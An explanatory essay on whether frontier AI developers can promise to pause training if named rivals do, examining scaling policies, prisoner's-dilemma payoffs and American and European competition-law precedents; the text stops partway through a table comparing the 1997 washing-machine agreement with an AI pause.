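# Can AI labs promise to pause if their rivals do? Scaling policies and competition law

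## Scaling policies, conditional pauses and why competition law matters

A conditional pause is a promise by an AI developer to stop training or releasing more capable models if, and only if, its named rivals stop too. Several large developers already publish policies on when they will hold back a dangerous model, and these seem like the natural place for such a promise. The obstacle is competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which forbids many agreements among rivals to make or sell less. As of December 2026, no court had decided whether a company that publishes the words "we will stop if our competitors stop" is describing its own plans or offering its competitors a deal.

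At least one frontier lab, meaning a company whose models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, has come close to making this promise. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company, which makes the Claude models, expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and they named no rivals and set no date. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still believed in November 2026 that a stop or pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted the industry to slow down instead. For competition law, the difference between slowing down and pausing is mostly one of degree, since rivals who agree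 to slow down are still agreeing to produce less than they otherwise would.

### What a scaling policy contains

A scaling policy ties a developer's further training or release of models to safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three are built on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it this way in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

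Karnofsky's worked example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment starts with a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model reaches his tripwire if, with its coaching, a malicious person could have a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes this person went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but has no deep expertise.

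Nobody can run the real experiment to see whether a model has reached the threshold, so developers mostly test something easier, such as whether it answers biology and chemistry questions as well as a person working without a model. A model that scores badly is unlikely to be able to replace an expert. A high score is weaker evidence that it could, because the model may have memorised similar questions. Even a low score can mislead if the testers prompted the model poorly. Because the tests are unreliable, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the model is near the threshold.

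The example requires two kinds of safeguards. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the model, and thieves must be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Finally, under a scaling policy, a developer that cannot provide the safeguards does not release or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that this likely means pausing further development once warning signs appear. A pause is therefore already part of an ordinary scaling policy, and the dispute is over what the developer should do about other developers.

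### Three clauses about stopping

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he saw that patchy enforcement could put careful developers at a disadvantage. A policy can deal with rivals in several ways. The example wordings below are not taken from any company's policy.

| Clause | Illustrative wording | If a rival races ahead | If all the named rivals stop |
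|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold pause | "If our model reaches the danger level before our safeguards are ready, we stop." | The developer stops once its own model crosses the line | The same |
| Competitor exception | "We may relax our safeguards if a rival without them is about to overtake us." | The developer may carry on | Its ordinary commitments stand |
| Conditional pause | "We stop if, and only if, the named rivals verifiably stop." | The developer carries on | The developer stops |

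A threshold pause depends only on the developer's own model and safeguards. Anthropic followed similar reasoning in November 2026 when it put off the initial stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, without making the delay depend on any rival. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that the company wanted better security and better alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions) than it had at the time.

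Karnofsky calls the competitor exception an escape clause. He suggested that early policies could let a company drop its commitments when someone who does not follow them is close to building a more capable model. The clause is meant to prevent a safety policy from putting the least careful developer in the lead.

A threshold pause with a broad competitor exception starts to resemble a conditional pause, because in both cases the developer stops only while no reckless rival threatens to overtake it. But the exception doesn't require rivals to do anything. The developer watches the market and reacts, as companies do all the time. The exception also doesn't apply until the developer's own model is dangerous enough to trigger the policy. A conditional pause can take effect before then, and it is useful only if rivals do something in return.

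### Why a lab would make its pause conditional

A lab that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and may do little to improve safety. Favaro and Clark accept that one lab could pause immediately, but they think this would mainly change which company is in front, and that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition making a similar point, citing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

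Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument before the petition, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. The first company to reach the market can win customers who then find it costly to switch, and can collect scarce data, hardware and researchers. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. They call this a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They concede that the argument requires at least a moderate advantage to going first, and that in many industries latecomers may do better.

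They use "cooperation" to mean that companies keep investing an acceptable amount in safety while competing in research. A pause requires more, since the research itself has to stop for a while. The incentives have the same structure, though, as a table with two labs shows. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better overall result for that lab.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
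|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better by one point in either case, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer to pause together and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

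Racing has the higher expected value for Lab A however much it trusts Lab B to pause. Askell and colleagues write *p* for the probability that the other side cooperates, and assume that a company cooperates when doing so has the higher expected value. With these numbers, pausing is worth 3*p* to Lab A and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is one point more for any value of *p*.

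Much depends on the payoff of 4 for racing while the other lab pauses. A lab that thinks racing ahead alone is dangerous even for itself might value that outcome at 2. Pausing then beats racing whenever 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, that is, whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to pause. In that case a believable public statement from B might be enough to get A to pause. Whether frontier labs are in the first situation or the second depends partly on what their leaders believe about the risks, and those leaders may disagree.

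Suppose Lab A in the first table publishes a conditional pause, and each lab can see at once whether the other has stopped. If B pauses, A pauses too and B gets 3, but if B races, A races too and B gets 1. B can no longer get 4, because that would require A to stay paused while B raced, so B does best to pause. A risks little by making the promise, since it can no longer end up pausing alone with 0. If B makes the same promise, A also has to choose between 3 and 1, which gives it the same reason to keep its word.

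Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from defecting alone, and a bad outcome if everyone defects. A verified conditional promise helps mainly by reducing the loss from cooperating alone and the gain from defecting alone.

All this depends on whether labs can verify that their rivals have paused. Suppose the honest lab catches a cheat with probability *v*, early enough to restart work before the cheat builds a lead. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3*v*, while a lab that pauses honestly gets 3. Pausing is therefore the better choice only if *v* is above one third. If the prize for racing alone is 10 instead of 4, *v* has to be above seven ninths, or about 78 per cent. Favaro and Clark give reasons to fear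 the harder case. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continues while the others pause could take the lead.

Companies that interact repeatedly can punish a cheat by withholding cooperation later, which makes cooperation somewhat easier to sustain. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think payoff tables for a single round make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. They also warn that very rapid progress could make the race resemble a single round again.

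Even when verification works, two labs that have each published "we stop if you stop" can keep their promises and still race forever, because neither has to stop first. Someone has to set the time when both stop, so Favaro and Clark want a credible pause to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

A lab with several rivals also has to choose which of them its pledge should name. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a December 2026 blog post from Tech Trenches, dismisses Anthropic's June statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This objection gets stronger as the list of rivals gets longer. If each of five rivals had an 80 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance of all five joining would be about 33 per cent. In practice the chances are probably linked, since each lab that joins makes joining safer for the next,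 so the true figure could be higher. A shorter list makes the condition easier to meet, but it leaves out at least one lab that could take the lead while the others pause.

### The legal difficulty

The same table describes a cartel if "pause" is replaced with "keep prices high" and "race" with "cut prices". A verified promise between two sellers then saves them from a price war at their customers' expense. Askell and colleagues use the price war as their example of a collective action problem that is good for the public, and note that antitrust law exists to preserve that kind of competition. They group a race to the bottom on safety with pollution, where competition leaves the public worse off, but a court may not accept the distinction as a defence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that labs which pause together look, on the face of it, like rivals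 who have agreed to stop work on their products and keep new ones off the market. A court could class that as an output restriction, which is an agreement among competitors to limit what they make, develop or sell. It could then condemn the pause under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on such agreements, without considering the safety case. A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement and so runs little legal risk, but it also achieves little. On Felstead's account, the commitments, notices and checks that would make a joint pause hold would also establish that an agreement exists. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic,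 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Two months later, a commentator in Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) wrote that it was still for the judge to decide.

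## What American antitrust law says about rivals who agree to hold back

The chatbot users who sued in September 2026 had a legal reason not to object to each company slowing down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal statute of 1890, applies to a "contract, combination . . . , or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so it requires an agreement between separate firms. Almost any contract restrains trade to some extent, since a buyer who commits to one supplier is no longer free to use another, so courts treat only unreasonable restraints as illegal.

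### Whether the rivals agreed

Rivals can make an agreement without meeting, signing anything or speaking to each other. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). In July 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, which together supplied about 75 per cent of the first-class feature films shown in the United States. Once the chain's most expensive cinemas had shown a film, he wanted the distributors to stop other cinemas from showing it for less than 25 cents or as half of a double bill. Most of the independent cinemas that witnesses described at trial charged 15 cents or less. Each letter named all eight distributors as addressees, so each knew that the others had received the same demands.

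The distributors largely did what he asked. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed it among themselves, but the Court upheld the finding that they had agreed. Each knew that the others had the letter, and the new terms were a sharp break with past practice. A distributor that imposed them alone risked losing business, but all eight could expect higher profits if they moved together. The defendants also failed to call the executives who could have denied an agreement, and the Court counted this against them. It added that the government did not need to prove a separate agreement among the distributors, because it was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

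A lab that publicly says it would lose too much by pausing alone, but would pause if its rivals did, is describing much the same incentive that helped the Court infer an agreement in 1939. But the cinema chain in that case wrote to eight named companies and was by far their largest customer in its cities, while a lab publishes its scaling policy for anyone to read, including its rivals. No court has decided whether those differences matter.

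Similar evidence failed to persuade the jury in *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1954. The owner of a new cinema in a Baltimore shopping district had asked each of the major distributors for first-run films, and all had refused for much the same reasons. They said that the cinema could draw on less than a tenth of the audience available to a downtown one, and that no downtown cinema would agree to share a first run with a nearby competitor. The Court upheld the jury's verdict for the distributors. The crucial question, it wrote, was whether their conduct came "from independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A jury may treat parallel conduct as evidence of an agreement, but such conduct doesn't prove one conclusively and is not an offence in itself. Earlier court decrees had found a conspiracy among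 the same distributors over first-run films, but these weren't conclusive either, because they did not concern Baltimore in the years at issue.

In a market with few sellers, a company may keep its prices high or its output low because it expects its rivals to do the same. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute over a cigarette price war, the Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful", even though buyers may pay as much as they would to a cartel. A judge would struggle to write an order against it, since no company can sensibly ignore what its rivals are doing.

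To show that parallel conduct came from an agreement, a plaintiff needs further evidence, which courts call "plus factors". Judges have no fixed list of these, but they commonly look for a motive to act together, a sudden change in practice, private communications between senior people, and conduct that would hurt the company unless its rivals did the same. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal trial court in San Francisco, considered several of these factors in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015). Guitar makers had adopted similar policies against advertising low prices, under pressure from a large retailer, and had attended the same trade meetings. The judges found that this did not plausibly suggest an agreement among the makers, because all companies want higher profits and attending a trade meeting is ordinary. They said that conduct against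 a company's own interest counts for more when acting alone would be so dangerous that no reasonable company would do it without an assurance from its rivals.

At this stage, a lab can help its case by producing tests of its own that showed a danger and led it to stop, because that reason does not depend on anyone else. A threshold pause is therefore easier to explain than a conditional pause. Even so, the wording of a conditional pause is not proof of an agreement. A company may announce how it will react to the market and then do so, and a court would have to decide whether the announcement and the rivals' response amounted to a common commitment.

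A court can dismiss an antitrust complaint before any of this evidence reaches a jury. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a complaint that four regional telephone companies had agreed to keep newcomers out and to stay out of one another's territories. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the companies' parallel behaviour. They also cited one chief executive's reported public remark that competing in another company's territory was "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but not right. The Court ordered the case dismissed. A complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an agreement, and facts that fit independent action equally well are not enough. The plaintiff need not show that an agreement is probable, but the facts must raise a reasonable expectation that discovery (the exchange of documents and testimony before trial) will turn up evidence of one.

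The justices worried that the cost of discovery would push companies to settle weak claims. For a lab, the ruling on a motion to dismiss also determines whether plaintiffs get to read its internal messages about its rivals. The complaint in *Twombly* failed despite the chief executive's remark, partly because he had also said in the same interview that entering those markets made no economic sense. A plaintiff can therefore cite executives' public statements, but a court will read them in context. If the court denies the motion, the plaintiff must later produce evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

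### Offers that nobody accepts

A company can be liable for proposing an agreement to a rival even if the rival does not accept. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the president of Braniff, a competing airline, told him to raise his fares by 20 per cent and promised to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's president recorded the call and did not accept. Without an agreement there was no Section 1 case, but a federal appeals court held in 1984 that the offer could be an attempt to monopolise under Section 2 of the same Act. Such a claim can succeed only if there was a dangerous probability that the companies would have gained monopoly power had the rival said yes.

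Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is broader. It prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has long used it against invitations to collude. Its 2006 case against Valassis particularly resembles a conditional pause. Valassis and its only rival, News America, sold the coupon booklets that come with American newspapers, and they were in a price war. On a public call with stock analysts in 2004, the head of Valassis announced that the company would stop undercutting News America's prices to win its customers, but would return to the price war if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC treated the announcement as an offer to News America.

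Valassis settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The FTC also alleged that Valassis had no legitimate business reason to give investors so much detail about its future prices. A lab could argue that the public has good reason to know when the lab will stop training a dangerous model. Still, the case suggests that making an offer public and conditional does not by itself remove the legal risk. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the usual outcome is an order not to repeat the conduct, so a lab whose offer goes unanswered has much less at stake than one whose rivals accept.

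### Which test the court applies

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the choice of legal test can decide the case, and the law firm Holland & Knight calls it "outcome-determinative" in a 2026 publication on agreements to pace AI development. Under the per se rule, a court condemns the agreement without hearing why the companies made it. The Supreme Court said in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979) that some practices are so "plainly anticompetitive", and so seldom have any redeeming virtue, that courts conclusively presume them illegal. Courts may occasionally condemn a harmless agreement under this rule, but they avoid a long economic inquiry, and companies know in advance what they must not do.

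The most influential statement of the rule comes from a case about rivals who took a product off the market. In the 1930s, small refiners in the American Midwest had more petrol than they could store and sold it at very low prices. The major oil companies arranged to buy up this surplus to keep the market price from falling, though they did not set a price. They argued that they were ending ruinous competition, and that federal officials had known of similar efforts and encouraged them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1940) restored criminal convictions that an appeals court had overturned. It held that an agreement to raise or stabilise prices is illegal whatever competitive evils it is supposed to cure, and that officials could not grant immunity by knowing about the scheme or tacitly approving it. For AI labs, this means that an official's encouragement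 is not a defence in itself.

A pause can fall under the same rule even if it doesn't mention prices. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on the number of college football games on television, the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn both price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal per se. Felstead relies on this passage when he classes a coordinated pause as a likely output restriction. But the Court didn't apply the per se rule to the television limits. College football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game and who may play, so the Court considered the association's justifications. It still struck down the limits because they raised prices, reduced the number of games viewers could watch and were not needed to keep the sport going.

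The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Broadcast Music*, where thousands of composers were selling the right to perform their music through a single licence at a single price. This was literally price-fixing, but the justices refused to condemn it per se because the licence gave broadcasters immediate access to the whole catalogue, which no composer could sell alone. Courts therefore have some room to look at what an agreement does before choosing the test. Labs could argue that no court has enough experience with safety pauses to presume that they are harmful. But a pause, unlike the music licence, does not obviously create a product that the companies could not offer separately.

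Companies can also avoid the per se rule under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, set out in the *Addyston Pipe* case of 1898. If someone sells a bakery and promises not to open another next door, the promise limits competition, but without it few people would pay much for the business. Because the promise serves a legitimate transaction, courts judge it by whether it is reasonable. To qualify, a restraint must be subordinate to a real joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Lawyers call a restraint without such a project "naked".

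Suppose two labs build a shared facility to test whether models can help people make biological weapons. A rule that neither lab may release a model while the facility is testing it might be ancillary, if the tests would be worthless without it. A promise to stop all frontier training for six months is much harder to describe as part of the testing project. If the labs created the project only to justify the pause, a court would probably disregard the project and judge the pause on its own.

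If the per se rule doesn't apply to an agreement, courts judge it under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court described the modern test in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a case about contracts that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper credit cards. The plaintiff must first show that the restraint substantially harms competition in a way that affects consumers. If it does, the defendant must show that the restraint also benefits competition. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably have achieved the same benefit. If the plaintiff fails to show this, the Ninth Circuit still weighs the harms against the benefits.

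American Express won at the first step because the plaintiffs had shown only that shops paid higher fees. The majority thought they had to show harm across the whole market for card transactions, including the cardholders who received rewards. But American Express's contracts were with its own customers, and the Court recognised that plaintiffs may need less elaborate proof of harm when the agreement is among direct competitors. Users who sued over a pause would point to delayed models and higher prices. The labs would then have to show a benefit that a court is willing to count, which is the main obstacle for the safety argument.

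### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court heard the classic version of the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to quote prices before a client had chosen an engineer. The client could reject the price and go to another engineer, but could not compare several prices at the start. The society said that price competition would tempt engineers to bid low and then cut corners, leaving the public with unsafe buildings and bridges.

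The Court ruled against the society without deciding whether this was true. It held that under the rule of reason, a judge considers only how an agreement affects competition. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant cannot justify an agreement by showing that its own industry is an exception. The justices called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

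Under the decision, competitors cannot justify an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition in their market is itself dangerous. The usual case for a coordinated pause, that racing leads labs to neglect safety, is close to this argument. Better evidence of the danger would not help, because the Court treated the argument as legally irrelevant. Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule would not help either, because the decision limits what counts as a benefit under the rule of reason.

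The decision leaves several other arguments open. The Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes regulate and promote competition, for example by stopping deceptive bids, and that a court may uphold them for that reason. So a lab could argue that a common safety standard lets customers compare products they could not otherwise judge, or makes them willing to buy products they would otherwise avoid. Both arguments depend on making the market work better, so they fit a rule about testing and disclosure fairly well but a halt to all training badly. The Court also said that an industry with special characteristics can ask Congress for an exemption.

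Felstead thinks frontier AI might be different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The Court assumed that buyers who can choose among competing offers will get better safety as well as better prices. That assumption is weak when a customer gains from a more capable model and strangers bear most of the danger. But the engineers' society had also relied on the safety of third parties, such as people who drive over a bridge but did not hire its engineer. To distinguish the case, a court would have to rely on the size of the AI risk, and the 1978 opinion has no exception for very large risks.

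The engineers also argued that the lower court had violated their free speech by ordering the society to stop declaring competitive bidding unethical. According to MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*, the Court held that neither free speech nor freedom of association protected the society's ban on competitive bidding. A lab therefore cannot rely on the First Amendment merely because its promise appears in a published statement of principles. If the promise is part of an illegal agreement, a court can restrict statements used to carry out that agreement.

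Eight years later, *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) dealt with a narrower claim about safety. Dental insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays before paying for treatment, so that they could refuse to cover unnecessary work. A group of dentists agreed not to send them, arguing that an insurer who looked only at an X-ray might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed. The Court did not apply the per se rule, but it found that the dentists had withheld something their customers wanted and had offered no benefit to competition in return. It compared their argument to the engineers', since both assumed that customers would make dangerous choices if they got what they asked for.

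The justices also pointed out that the dentists had no good evidence of harm to patients. This suggests that evidence about safety may matter in a case, although it is hard to say how much, because the Court had rejected their safety argument in principle as well. The dentists also argued that state law prohibited the insurers' use of X-rays. The Court replied that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice even if it is unlawful. Labs that believe a rival is breaking safety law can report it to the authorities, but an agreement to punish or exclude the rival would carry antitrust risk.

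*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved a group with a more sympathetic cause. Washington, D.C., paid lawyers who defended poor people accused of crimes so little that many took on too many cases. In 1983 about a hundred of them agreed to accept no new cases until the city raised their fees. The courts soon ran short of defence lawyers, and the city gave in. The lawyers said that higher fees would mean better representation, which the Constitution guarantees. The Court assumed that their cause might be worthwhile but still condemned the boycott per se. *The Legacy Justice Stevens Left on Antitrust* (2019) recounts that the majority saw a plan to "obtain higher prices for their services" through a joint refusal to serve a customer.

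The lawyers had also argued that their boycott was political expression and that the government should at least have to prove they had the power to harm the market. The majority compared the per se rule to a speed limit. Some people can speed safely, but the police need not prove that a particular speeder was dangerous. Malina's *Trial Lawyers and ARCO* places the 1990 ruling against fifteen years in which the courts had been moving back towards the rule of reason. The ruling therefore shows that the per se rule can still apply to an agreement with a public purpose, even when judges generally prefer to hear justifications.

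Labs could distinguish their case from the lawyers' by arguing that a pause would lose them money. The Court had earlier protected a civil rights boycott whose participants sought no special commercial advantage, and it contrasted that case with the lawyers' demand for higher fees. But a plaintiff would answer that a joint pause can help the labs commercially, because it saves them enormous spending on computing power and protects the leaders from being overtaken. The Court restated the general principle in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it unanimously refused to give college sport special treatment because of its social importance and wrote that such requests belong in Congress.

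Some decisions are more favorable to defendants. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court accepted that limits on dentists' advertising might help competition, since patients find it hard to judge the quality of care, and it sent the case back for a fuller inquiry. A federal appeals court went further in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). It allowed doctors to defend a boycott of chiropractors by proving that they had a genuine and reasonable concern for scientific patient care and could not have met it in a less restrictive way. The association still lost, in part because it had not shown that a campaign to educate the public would have failed. Labs could cite these cases, but neither upheld an agreement to stop producing.

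### Penalties and plaintiffs

Section 1 is a criminal statute as well as a civil one. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Courts can set higher fines, up to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. The Justice Department normally brings criminal charges only in clear cases such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, often where the companies tried to hide what they were doing. A prosecution over a publicly announced safety pause would be unusual, but the statute doesn't rule it out.

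Civil claims are the more likely danger. The Justice Department can ask a court to end an agreement, and so can private plaintiffs it threatens to injure. Anyone whose business or property it has already injured can recover three times the loss, plus legal fees. Customers can combine their claims in a class action, so small overcharges to millions of subscribers can add up to a very large claim. Federal law generally limits these damages to people who bought directly from one of the conspirators, as many chatbot subscribers do, but many states also allow claims by indirect buyers.

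Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the entire harm, including harm from sales that its rivals made. If a court found that four labs' pause cost their customers $1 billion, it would triple the damages to $3 billion. If three of the labs had settled for $200 million each, the court would subtract $600 million from that total, and the fourth could owe the remaining $2.4 billion. Federal antitrust law gives it no right to make the others contribute. Every lab therefore has a reason to settle early, even if it thinks it would probably win. Plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving the loss, because they would need to show what models the labs would have released without the pause, and at what price.

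Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from working together, even if the case would fail. He cites a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law already allows. Guidance from the federal agencies would reduce uncertainty about what the agencies will do, but it would not bind everyone who can sue.

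Even if the Justice Department leaves a pause alone, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue. State attorneys general can bring treble-damages claims under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most can also use their own states' antitrust laws. The next administration may also change the department's policy. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to claim damages and federal prosecutors have five to bring charges, so a lab could face a case over a pause after the officials who tolerated it have left.

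## Earlier agreements among rivals to hold back a technology, in America and Europe

The engineers, dentists and lawyers in those cases restricted services they already sold. A pause would delay a new technology, and the closest American precedent for that concerns smog.

### Smog controls and the 1969 decree

In January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes, which then caused about 60 per cent of the country's air pollution. The department alleged that the carmakers had used this cooperation to delay the devices, starting as early as 1953.

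According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), the government charged carmakers with eliminating competition in pollution controls at every stage from research to installation. The companies had also signed an agreement in 1955 to share their patents on these controls. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but a company gains little by inventing something its rivals will get too. If the companies also agree on when to install a device, none of them has to fear that a rival will install it first and show regulators that it works.

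The case never reached trial. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and in October 1969 the judge approved a consent decree, which is a court order that both sides accept without a ruling on who was right. Several states, counties and cities objected because they wanted a trial or an admission of liability that they could use in their own claims for triple damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. The judge preserved the grand jury's evidence for claimants who could show good cause to see it. If labs settled with the government over a pause, private plaintiffs might likewise be able to obtain some of the evidence.

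The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later revised the decree. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) barred the companies from conspiring to limit the development or sale of pollution controls, agreeing to delay installing them, or agreeing to withhold their separate views from regulators. The companies could still do lawful research together, and the judgment exempted agreements that the Justice Department had approved in writing. The original decree had also barred them from sharing confidential information about their emission controls, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

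Private plaintiffs also sued the carmakers, but the judge noted in a 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that they had not tried to prove a delay in any particular device. Labs that paused openly would give plaintiffs evidence of a delay by announcing it.

An AI pause would work much like the alleged conspiracy, because each company would give up the chance to move first in return for assurance that the others had done the same. But the carmakers allegedly held back equipment that protected the public from their product, while the labs would hold back the product itself. The two would be more alike if a pause also stopped labs from developing or installing better safeguards. The decree has limited weight as a precedent because it bound only the companies that accepted it and no judge found that they had broken the law.

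### The carmakers who settled with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than President Trump wanted. By September the Justice Department had opened an antitrust inquiry, which Ford and Honda confirmed (Fortune, 2019). Each company was free to negotiate with the state. But officials wanted to know whether the four had first agreed among themselves on the outlines of the deal, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe of Auto Makers in CA Emissions Deal*.

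The department closed the inquiry in February 2020. A person familiar with the inquiry told the Associated Press that officials had found no violation, but the department issued no statement, so other companies cannot tell which facts mattered. California's governor called the charges a "sham" meant to keep more carmakers from joining the deal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Closes Antitrust Probe of Automakers Over Emissions Deal*.

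Each lab could do something similar by making its own safety commitments to a government without first discussing them with the others. But labs that pause would have a harder case to defend than the carmakers did. The carmakers had promised to sell cleaner cars, not to stop developing new ones, and an administration that opposed their deal still investigated them for months.

### Article 101 and its exception

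European law has a ban similar to Section 1 of the Sherman Act but gives companies more room to defend an agreement. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their trade associations and "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on production, technical development and investment, and a joint halt to training could limit all three.

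In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. Telling a rival privately about future plans can be enough. Public announcements are harder to judge. In 1993 the EU's Court of Justice held that wood pulp producers' quarterly price announcements to customers did not in themselves break the rule, because they left each producer unsure what the others would do. In 2016 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, was more suspicious of shipping lines that regularly published their planned price increases. Fourteen lines promised to change their announcements, and the Commission closed the case without finding that they had broken the law.

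Neither case settles how European law would treat a published conditional pause. Unlike a price list, such an announcement tells rivals how the lab will respond to them. But it leaves the lab's actual conduct uncertain until the rivals act.

Some agreements are so likely to harm competition that the Commission does not have to prove their effects. Lawyers call these restrictions "by object", and they are the nearest European equivalent of agreements that American courts condemn per se. In Europe, however, the companies can still defend such an agreement under Article 101(3). They must prove that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress; that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit; that every restriction is indispensable to achieving it; and that the agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

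### Inefficient washing machines

In 1997 most of Europe's washing-machine makers agreed, through their trade association CECED, to stop making or importing the least efficient machines. EU energy labels graded machines from A, the best, to G. The makers would drop classes E, F and G at the end of that year and class D two years later, with a few exceptions. These classes accounted for 10 to 11 per cent of sales overall, but more than a third for some large makers.

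The European Commission approved the agreement on 24 January 2000. Manuel Martínez López, a Commission official, wrote in its *EC Competition Policy Newsletter* (2000) that this was the Commission's first formal decision on an agreement by almost all the makers in a market to eliminate products that failed environmental criteria. The parties held more than 95 per cent of the market.

The Commission first found that the agreement restricted competition by object. Customers could no longer choose the less efficient machines, and makers that had already stopped producing those machines no longer had to compete with them. The agreement therefore had to meet all four conditions for an exception. The table compares the reasoning in the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) with what labs would probably have to show. The date printed in that title is a year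 too early.

| Condition | Washing machines | An AI pause |
|---|---|---|
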